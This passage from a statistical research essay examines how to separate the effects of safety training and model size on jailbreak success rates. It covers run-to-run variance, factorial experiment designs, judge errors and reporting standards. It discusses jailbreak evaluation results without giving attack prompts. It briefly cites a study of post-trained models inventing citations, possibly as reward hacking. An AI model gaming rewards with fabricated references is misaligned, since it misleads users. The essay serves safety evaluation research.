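| Jailbreaks, second judge | 23% (4% to 37%) | 49% | 28% |
| Harmless requests, main judge | 12% (0% to 30%) | 72% (50% to 89%) | 16% |

(The last two rows are not corrected for the judge's errors.)

The jailbreak data don't establish whether the recipe or the run matters more, and Chang and colleagues don't claim a ranking. The intervals are this wide even with 150 carefully matched models, which is useful context for judging a share computed from 21 unmatched ones.

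Size and safety training account for none of the variance in this split because neither varies, but smaller experiments in the same paper show that both can have a large effect.

For one data recipe, Chang and colleagues gave the same safety training to models of three sizes, with 12 models at each size. The average non-refusal rate was 78.4% at 150 million parameters, 70.3% at 300 million and 49.1% at 1 billion, a fall of about 11 points per doubling of model size. The fitted fall in Report #164 was 0.6 points per doubling, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the smallest model in that report is larger than any of these. The larger DataDecide models were also trained on more data, so the fall is a combined effect of parameters and data. Some of the fall may also come from errors by the judge, which misses many refusals. Across the 150 models, the average non-refusal rate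 was 52.8% according to the judge and about 28% according to a check against human labels.

Changing the safety data had a similarly large effect. The original post-training included 110,800 safety examples, about 13% of the supervised fine-tuning examples. Chang and colleagues replaced them with the same number from other public collections, keeping the number of refusals of harmful requests the same. The average non-refusal rate fell from 49% to 25% for the main recipe and by 16 and 14 points for two others, although the researchers had expected it to rise.

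This is some of the cleanest evidence that safety training affects resistance to jailbreaks, because the pretrained models and the rest of the training stayed the same. The comparison varied the kind of safety data, not the amount, so it doesn't show what a company would gain by spending more. Later training can counteract safety data, as in Tulu 3 and in OLMo 2 1B, a released model of the same size. OLMo 2 1B's non-refusal rate on the same prompts rose from 24.8% after supervised fine-tuning to 38.7% after preference training and 42.8% in the final version.

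The total variance among the 150 models is about 24 squared points. If the models had been split evenly between the two sets of safety data, a gap of 24 points between the halves would have added 12² = 144, and safety data would have accounted for about 86% of the variance. With a gap of 14 points, the figure would have been about 67%. In both cases, the share of data recipe would have fallen from about half to less than a fifth, even though the recipe mattered just as much as before.

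The second set of safety data also limits the conclusion about twins. Models that shared a pretraining run but had different safety data had a correlation of 0.558, compared with 0.811 for models from separate runs with the same safety data. Chang and colleagues had predicted the opposite, so they restrict their claim to models with the same post-training. The drop came almost entirely from one source of test prompts, whose training examples were in the original safety data but not in the replacement. On prompts from the other source, models with the same run and different safety data were still slightly more alike than models from separate runs.

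### Comparisons with one run per model

Most safety comparisons test a single training run, because a company usually releases only one. Chang and colleagues measured how often this ranks two data recipes wrongly. They compared the non-refusal rates of one model from each recipe, then checked whether the order matched that of the recipes' averages across six models each. The order was reversed in 23.4% of cases, and still in 14.8% when the averages differed by at least 2 points.

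One model's rate typically differs from the long-run average for its recipe by about 3.4 points (the square root of 2.7² + 2.1²). If we compare one model from each of two equally good recipes, luck alone produces a difference with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, and about one comparison in 20 will show a gap of more than 9.5 points. More responses from the same two models wouldn't help, because sampling error is only 0.15 points here. Only more training runs would help, and the number needed depends on the size of the effect researchers want to detect.

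Run-to-run variation of 3.4 points doesn't explain the largest gaps in Report #164, where Anthropic's and Nvidia's mean ASRs differ by about 30 points. If the 21 ASRs have a standard deviation of 15 points, this variation would account for about 5% of their variance. It matters more in the middle of the ranking, where developers are a few points apart.

Chance variation between training runs also affects the experiments on size. Ganguli and colleagues had one model in each of their 12 cells, and Ehghaghi and colleagues had one for each size or training stage. A difference of 2 to 5 points between two sizes of Qwen2.5 could easily come from this variation. If larger models vary about as much as these small ones, the 40-point rise across Tulu 3's stages is too large to explain this way.

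Single runs are even less reliable for ranking attacks. The disguise that worked best on one model, out of 91, also worked best on its twin in 67% of pairs, but it worked best on another run of the same recipe in only 27% of pairs. When one disguise led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed on a separate run about a quarter of the time. Testers who collect attacks that worked on one model and use them on others will also make the first model look worse than it is. On the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model, another run of the same recipe failed to refuse about 7% less often, even after Chang and colleagues allowed for lucky responses.

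These results suggest another explanation for Failure First's finding that models from the same developer tend to fail on the same prompts. Some of a company's models may be post-trained versions of the same pretrained model, in which case their shared weaknesses would come from that pretraining run rather than the company's approach to safety. This can't explain all of the pairs, because models of different sizes normally come from separate pretraining runs.

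It isn't clear how far these results apply to commercial models, which are hundreds of times larger. The trend with model size depended on whether the judge marked refusals or harmful answers. For refusals, the difference in correlation between twins and separate runs was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion, which might suggest that runs become more alike as models grow. For harmful answers, the difference rose from 0.064 at 150 million to 0.165 at 1 billion.

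## Study designs that could separate training from scale

A study of training and scale should first state its estimand, which is the exact change in attack success rate (ASR) it is meant to measure. One example is the average change in ASR, against a stated set of jailbreaks, if a developer doubled the size of a 1-billion-parameter model and kept its data sources and safety training the same. Report #164 has no estimand, because its conclusion about investment in safety doesn't specify the amount of investment, the models or the attacks.

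Chouldechova and colleagues recommend describing attacks with a threat model, which specifies what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker wants answered, and what the attacker can do. They liken comparing mismatched attack success rates to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. A study would make the same mistake if it measured the effect of size with one attempt per request and the effect of safety training with 50.

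### Effects and their prices

Write μ(s, r) for the average ASR, over many training runs, of models with size s and safety recipe r. Comparing them with a smaller size s₀ and a basic recipe r₀ gives

effect of the recipe at size s = μ(s, r) − μ(s, r₀)

effect of size under recipe r = μ(s, r) − μ(s₀, r)

interaction = [μ(s, r) − μ(s, r₀)] − [μ(s₀, r) − μ(s₀, r₀)].

In the invented four-cell example, heavier training lowers ASR by 50 points for large models and 5 points for small ones, so the interaction is −45 points. A study with four sizes and three recipes has two recipe effects at each size and three size effects under each recipe. An analyst can average these effects but has to state the weight given to each.

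We still can't tell from these effects whether training matters more than scale. Doubling the parameter count is a definite change, but "more safety training" could mean a thousand extra examples or a new method. We need a common unit, such as cost, to compare the two.

Computation is the easiest resource to estimate. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard estimate that pretraining takes 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. If the data grow in proportion to the model, doubling the number of parameters quadruples the computation.

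Chang and colleagues report that pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model took about 745 hours on an H200 chip, and post-training it took about 30. By the 6ND rule, pretraining a 300-million-parameter model would take about 67 hours. Pretraining the larger model takes about 680 more chip-hours, and its non-refusal rate was 21 points lower, which works out to about 32 chip-hours per point. Replacing the safety data lowered the rate by 24 points without using any more chip time.

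Chip-hours leave out the work of writing or collecting better safety data. They also leave out the cost of running the larger model, which is higher for every answer it gives. On the other hand, a larger model is usually better at other tasks, which is normally why a company builds it. The choice of unit can also reverse a ranking. Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training than smaller ones but more computation.

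Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero but is useless. A fair comparison could therefore require the models produced by every training recipe to refuse no more than, say, 5% of harmless requests.

### A factorial experiment with 72 models

A factorial design tests every combination of the chosen sizes and recipes. Suppose a laboratory chooses four sizes (125, 250 and 500 million and 1 billion parameters), three safety recipes, three pretraining seeds and two post-training seeds. It pretrains 12 models, one for each pairing of size and pretraining seed, and makes six copies of each. It then trains two copies with each recipe, giving each the examples in a different order. This gives 72 models, six for each combination of size and recipe.

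The recipes could contain 0, 50,000 or 100,000 safety examples, with ordinary examples making up the difference so that all the models get the same amount of post-training. This would measure the effect of the amount of safety training.

Every recipe starts from exact copies of the same 12 pretrained models, so differences between recipes can't come from the starting models. The seeds randomise the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. The laboratory should also randomise which machines train which models, and when. Chang and colleagues changed a software setting partway through their project to speed up training, and afterwards compared models almost entirely within the same batch. If one batch had contained only small models and the other only large ones, the researchers couldn't have separated the effect of size from that of the setting.

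The architecture, data sources, test prompts, judge and settings for generating answers should stay fixed. For attacks that adapt to each model, the laboratory can fix the attacker's budget instead of the prompts. It should report different kinds of attack separately, since Ehghaghi and colleagues found that model size mattered a lot for one kind and very little for another.

A study that varies model size cannot hold both the total training data and the data per parameter fixed. Magnusson and colleagues used 100 tokens per parameter, which would give the 125-million-parameter model 12.5 billion tokens and the largest model 100 billion. The measured effect of size would then include the effect of more data, so this design is better for predicting what happens when a company scales up in the usual way. Giving every model 100 billion tokens would isolate the effect of parameter count, but the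 smallest model would get an unusual 800 tokens per parameter.

The DataDecide models could help separate the effect of parameter count from the effect of the amount of training data, because some of the small ones were trained far past their planned length. One 150-million-parameter model was trained for 351,260 steps, about nine times as many as planned. A researcher could give the same safety training to an early and a late version of this model and measure the effect of training length at a fixed size. But the early version might not be equivalent to a model that was meant to stop there, because developers normally lower the learning rate (how much each step changes the parameters) towards the end of training.

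The laboratory also has to tune each recipe fairly at each size. A learning rate that suits a large model may work badly for a small one, which would exaggerate the benefit of size. Magnusson and colleagues set the learning rate and batch size for pretraining with formulas that depend on model size. For safety training, the laboratory could allow the same number of trial runs for each of the 12 combinations and choose the best settings by a rule fixed in advance, using prompts that are not in the final test. The experiment would then estimate the effect of a recipe after equal tuning effort, rather than its effect with identical settings.

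Preference training is harder to equalise across model sizes. Its examples are pairs of answers, one marked as better, and developers often generate them with the model they are training. Chang and colleagues gave all their models pairs that another developer had prepared for a different model. This keeps the data identical, but the pairs may suit some models better than others.

The test prompts must not overlap with any recipe's training data. If they overlapped with only one recipe's data, that recipe would look better than it was. Chang and colleagues removed 194 prompts that overlapped with their training data, and another 46 that used the same disguises as some of those 194.

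### Why training runs count and prompts do not

If each of the 72 models answered 3,000 prompts 20 times, the experiment would produce more than 4 million responses. All of a model's responses depend on the same training run, so treating them as independent evidence about size would be a mistake, called pseudoreplication.

If a study used one model of each size and collected as many responses as Chang and colleagues did, sampling error alone would give the difference between two sizes a standard error of 0.2 points. Variation between training runs raises the standard error to about 4.9 points, so a confidence interval that ignored this variation would be 23 times too narrow.

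For n_B pretraining runs with n_P post-training seeds each, the standard error of the average is

√[σ_B²/n_B + σ_P²/(n_B × n_P)].

With Chang and colleagues' standard deviations of 2.7 points between pretraining runs (σ_B) and 2.1 between post-training seeds (σ_P), the standard errors are, in points:

| Pretraining runs | 1 post-training seed each | 2 seeds each | 4 seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|
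| 1 | 3.44 | 3.11 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 2.43 | 2.20 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 1.79 | 1.69 |

Repeating only the post-training takes little compute, but it soon stops making the average more precise. Four post-training seeds on one pretraining run give a less precise average than one seed on each of two runs. With one seed per pretraining run, reaching a standard error of 1 point takes 12 runs. With fewer than eight runs, no number of post-training seeds can bring the error down to 1 point.

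Each combination in the 72-model experiment has three pretraining runs with two seeds each, so its average ASR has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Comparisons between recipes can be more precise than comparisons between sizes, because every recipe uses the same pretraining runs. If a run happens to lower ASR by the same amount under two recipes, that effect cancels when we subtract one recipe's average from the other's.

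| Comparison | Standard error if a run's luck carries over fully between recipes | Standard error if it does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Two sizes, same recipe | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Two recipes, same size | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Interaction between two sizes and two recipes | 1.7 | 3.6 |

The truth probably lies between the two columns. When Chang and colleagues compared models with different safety data, the correlation across prompts was 0.558 for models from the same pretraining run and 0.470 for models from different runs. This gap is about half the size of the gap when the safety data were the same. But these correlations reflect which prompts succeed, and a run's average ASR may not follow the same pattern.

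An experiment like this has an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 0.05 level if the effect is about three standard errors. With 72 models, it could therefore detect an interaction of 5 to 11 points, which is much smaller than the 45 points in the four-cell example. It could still miss a smaller interaction that a company would care about.

Fitting a line through all four sizes under one recipe gives a slope with a standard error of about 0.8 points per doubling. This is precise enough to detect the fall of about 11 points per doubling that Chang and colleagues saw, but not the 0.6 points in Report #164.

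These calculations assume that models of every size vary as much as those with 1 billion parameters, which may be optimistic. Non-refusal rates ranged from 63.5% to 77.5% among 12 models with 300 million parameters, compared with 46.2% to 51.9% among 12 models with 1 billion.

### Estimating the interaction

The analyst can fit the model

ASR = overall mean + size + recipe + (size × recipe) + pretraining run + (run × recipe) + post-training seed.

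Size differs only between pretraining runs, so the analyst should compare differences between sizes with the variation among runs of the same size, which has 8 degrees of freedom. Recipes differ within each run, so the analyst should compare the recipe effect and its interaction with size against how much a recipe's effect varies among runs of the same size, which has 16. Agricultural researchers call this a split-plot design, because a farmer might irrigate whole fields but put a different fertiliser on each strip within them.

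A permutation test for an effect of size has to follow the same structure, shuffling the size labels among the 12 pretraining runs and keeping the six models from each run together. Even if size had no effect, it would on average explain 3/11, or 27%, of the variance among the runs' mean scores by chance.

The analyst should also decide in advance whether to measure the interaction between model size and attack in percentage points or log-odds. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* tested 12 models on 400 plain harmful requests, then on the same requests inside published jailbreak templates. The templates raised the attack success rate by 7.6 to 59.0 percentage points, with much larger increases for small models. In log-odds, the increases ranged only from 1.7 to 2.9, and the average increases for small and large models were nearly equal after adjusting for plausible judge errors. An analyst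 could therefore report a strong interaction or almost none, depending on the unit.

Differences in the judge's errors could also account for much of the fall from 49% to 25% that Chang and colleagues measured after replacing the safety data. In an audit of models with the original safety data, covering all 25 pretraining recipes, people agreed with 53% of the responses that the judge had marked as non-refusals, and the judge had caught 98% of the real ones. With the replacement data, the figures were 76% and 89%. The corrected rate is

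judge's rate × (share of marked non-refusals that are real) / (share of real non-refusals that the judge marks).

This gives about 26% with the original data and 21% with the replacement, so the drop shrinks from 24 percentage points to 5. But the first audit may not apply to the models in this comparison. Among responses from the matching pretraining recipe, people agreed with 75% of the judge's non-refusal labels, which would make the drop about 16 points, but that figure is based on only ten responses. Safety data probably lowered the rate, but we can't say by how much.

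The 72-model experiment therefore needs human labels for every combination of size and recipe. A hundred responses from each combination would make 1,200, as many as Chang and colleagues labelled for one of their checks.

By their figures, pretraining the 12 models would take about 3,000 chip-hours, and post-training and testing all 72 would take roughly another 1,700. The total is slightly less than their main grid of models took. Three more pretraining runs at 8 billion parameters, with the same amount of data per parameter, would take about 143,000 chip-hours. A small research group could run the experiment with models of up to 1 billion parameters, but not at the size of most models that people use.

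### Cheaper designs and their assumptions

Researchers can avoid the cost of pretraining by starting from one open model and changing only its safety training. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 7B, which had already had general post-training, to draft an answer and check it for safety before replying. The researchers varied the amount of training, using 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 examples from a set of 80,000. They measured resistance to jailbreaks, refusals of harmless requests and general reasoning. This design estimates the effect of each amount of extra training on Qwen2.5 7B, but applying the result to other models means assuming they would respond in the same way.

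Repeating the experiment on several sizes can test that assumption if the models differ in little else. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained several open models on another model's responses to prevent jailbreaks, but jailbreaks succeeded more often afterwards. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, had the largest increase. The researchers then tried three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters and found increases there too, with Gemma again among the worst affected. They consider architecture a more plausible explanation than size. But Gemma models also share data and earlier training, so we can't attribute the larger increases to architecture specifically.

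Another option is to remove safety behaviour, as *When No Benchmark Exists* did by removing refusals from three sizes of Qwen3.5. A randomly chosen test run of the ordinary model gets a safer score than one of the altered model with a probability of 1.00 at 4 billion parameters, 0.98 at 9 billion and 1.00 at 35 billion. These probabilities are too close to their maximum to show whether the effect of removing refusals grows with size. The average difference in scores would be more informative, but it would still measure how much a model's safety depends on its refusals, which may differ from what a developer would gain by adding more safety training.

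A third approach compares the pretrained and post-trained versions of each model in a family. Subtracting one ASR from the other gives the effect of post-training at that size, and comparing these differences across sizes gives the interaction between post-training and scale. This assumes that the developer used the same recipe at every size. The differences also include the effects of all post-training, including learning to follow instructions. A pretrained model may fail to answer a harmful request only because it continues the text instead of answering it.

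*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compares how often models invent references before and after post-training. The average rate rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations raised the rate by 47.8 percentage points more in the post-trained models than in the pretrained ones. Training may have rewarded the models for answers that looked well sourced, but Naboulsi concedes that instruction-following could also explain the result. Separating the two explanations would take an experiment that changed the reward during training. Likewise, a study of jailbreaks would have to change the safety examples and keep the rest of post-training the same.

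Difference-in-differences can be applied to successive releases. Suppose developer A adds safety training between two releases and its ASR falls from 40% to 20%, while developer B leaves its safety training unchanged and its ASR falls from 10% to 5%. We use B's fall to estimate what A's ASR would have been without the added training. If we apply B's fall in percentage points, A's ASR would have been 35%, so the added training accounts for 15 points. If we apply B's fall in log-odds instead, A's ASR would have been about 24%, so the added training accounts for only about 4 points.

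The design assumes that, without the change in safety training, the two developers' attack success rates would have changed in parallel on whichever measurement scale the analyst uses. Comparing several earlier releases from both developers would help to check this, but it couldn't rule out a change in data, size or filters at the same time as the change in safety training. Companies often change many things in one release.

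The cheapest design is a regression on existing models that compares sizes within each developer:

ASR = a_j + b_j × doublings + error.

Each developer j has its own starting level a_j and slope b_j, and the analyst estimates the average slope and how much the slopes vary. This removes stable differences between developers. It requires models of at least two sizes from each developer, preferably many more, and assumes that nothing else relevant changes with size within a developer.

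*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* shows how that assumption can fail. With jailbreak templates, the attack success rate fell from 70.8% to 12.6% between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models and from 65.6% to 17.4% for Llama, or about 8 points per doubling of model size in both families. But the small models ran in a compressed form on a free cloud chip, while the largest ran on commercial services. The Llama models also came from two generations. The paper acknowledges that it can't separate size from these differences, and says that running one model in both setups would be the decisive check.

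*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022) points out that we can't test the assumption of no hidden confounding. It suggests a sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. We can do a simple one for Qwen2.5. ASR fell by about 5 points per doubling of parameters between the 0.5 and 7 billion models, which both ran on the free chip. It fell by about 11.5 points per doubling between 7 and 72 billion, where the service changed. If the earlier slope had continued, the largest model's ASR would have been about 34% instead of 12.6%.

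The change of service, or some other hidden difference, would therefore need an effect of 21 points to explain the steeper fall, and 39 points to explain the whole difference between the 7-billion and 72-billion models. Extra safety training for the largest model could plausibly account for 21 points, given the effect sizes in experiments so far. An effect of 39 points is harder to believe, so size probably matters in this family, but the slope is very uncertain.

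### Open models that researchers could use

Several developers release models from different stages of training, so many of these designs need no new pretraining. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists OLMo 2 releases at four sizes, with separate versions after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses OLMo 3 7B, whose developers post-trained one pretrained model in three ways: for explicit reasoning, for conversation, and with reinforcement learning alone. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses PolyPythias, a collection of models trained with many random seeds at each size.

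| Models | Sizes | Useful for | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataDecide | 14 sizes, 4 million to 1 billion | Size, data and three pretraining seeds | No safety training, and some reruns stop early |
| PolyPythias | 5 sizes, 14 to 410 million | Ten pretraining seeds per size | Very small, with no safety training |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion | Post-training stages at four sizes | Safety examples mixed with others |
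| OLMo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | Different post-training on one pretrained 7-billion model | Recipes differ in much besides safety |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8 and 70 billion | Post-training stages at two sizes | Listed stages differ between sizes |

DataDecide comes closest to supplying the pretrained models for the 72-model experiment. Below 1 billion parameters, the training runs for its second and third seeds stop at 25% of the computation used for the largest model. By the 6ND rule, this is enough to finish training a model with up to about 500 million parameters, but a 750-million-parameter model would be less than halfway through. Chang and colleagues have released their safety-trained models at three sizes, so other researchers can test new attacks on them without training anything.

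Apertus 1.5 is useful for checking whether results hold at larger sizes. The developers' report, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), describes releases of the models, training data and code. It lists versions of both model sizes after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning, but it lists a separate version after preference training for only the 8-billion-parameter model. The final models may therefore differ in training recipe as well as size, so comparing the versions after supervised fine-tuning would be safer.

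### What outsiders cannot test in closed models

Outsiders usually can't obtain the pretrained version of a closed frontier model, change its safety training or repeat its pretraining. They often don't know its size either. They can compare its ASR with that of other models and look for sudden changes between releases, but they can't tell whether a change came from safety training, new data or a filter.

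Even developers would find it extremely expensive to repeat the pretraining of a frontier model several times just to measure random variation. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each pretraining run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 hours on an A100, an older chip. A developer with one run at each size would have to assume that the variation seen in small models also applies to large ones.

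Testing several safety recipes on one frontier model is much more realistic, because post-training costs far less than pretraining. The developer could also use the same recipes on its smaller models and publish the effect at each size. This would show whether the benefit of safety training grows or shrinks across those models, though one run per size would leave some doubt about whether size was the reason.

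Even without new experiments, it would help if developers disclosed more about their models. The most useful facts are the total and active parameter counts, the amount of pretraining data, and whether different models share a pretraining run or were trained on a larger model's answers. Developers could also publish the number and type of safety examples, the filters in use, and attack success rates after each stage of post-training. If they won't publish these, they could give outside testers access to the models with filters switched off and to versions from before safety training. The testers could then measure how much protection the filters and the safety training each add.

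### What an observational report should publish

Surveys of released models will remain common because they are cheap. They should state the estimand, then give the size of each effect with a confidence interval in percentage points or log-odds. If they also report variance shares, they should give each share's interval, its degrees of freedom and the share that meaningless labels would produce. Report #164, for example, gave a share of 65.3% without noting that meaningless labels would be expected to produce 55%.

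A plot of ASR against size, with a separate line for each developer and an interval around each point, would show whether the effect of size seems to differ between developers. It would also show which developers have only one point, and so no line to compare. In Report #164, this would be true of at least five of the 12 developers.

One overall score can hide differences that matter to a buyer. *When No Benchmark Exists* compared two model families for use in the Norwegian public sector and found that the safer choice depended on the type of scenario and on whether the comparison used average scores or severe failures. The paper recommends reporting scores, differences between models, rates of severe failure and uncertainty together, along with the judge and the model that conducted the test. Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to report the judge's error rates for each kind of attack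 as well as for each model.

Planning the analysis in advance makes it harder to choose the most striking result afterwards. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses, statistical models and rules for excluding data before testing any language model, and wrote titles for papers reporting null results. One of the main predictions, an interaction, failed. The study had a 73% chance of detecting the expected effect with 12 models and 83% with 15, which helps readers judge how much the failure means.

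The raw data matter most, because other people can use them to correct a poor analysis. For Report #164, a 21-row table would be enough to run a permutation test, fit developer and size together, and check how much the result depends on a few models. Each row would need the exact model and release date, the developer, the parameter count and whether that count is a guess, the number of responses, and the ASR. Results for each prompt would be even better, because readers could then repeat the comparison using only the prompts given to every model.
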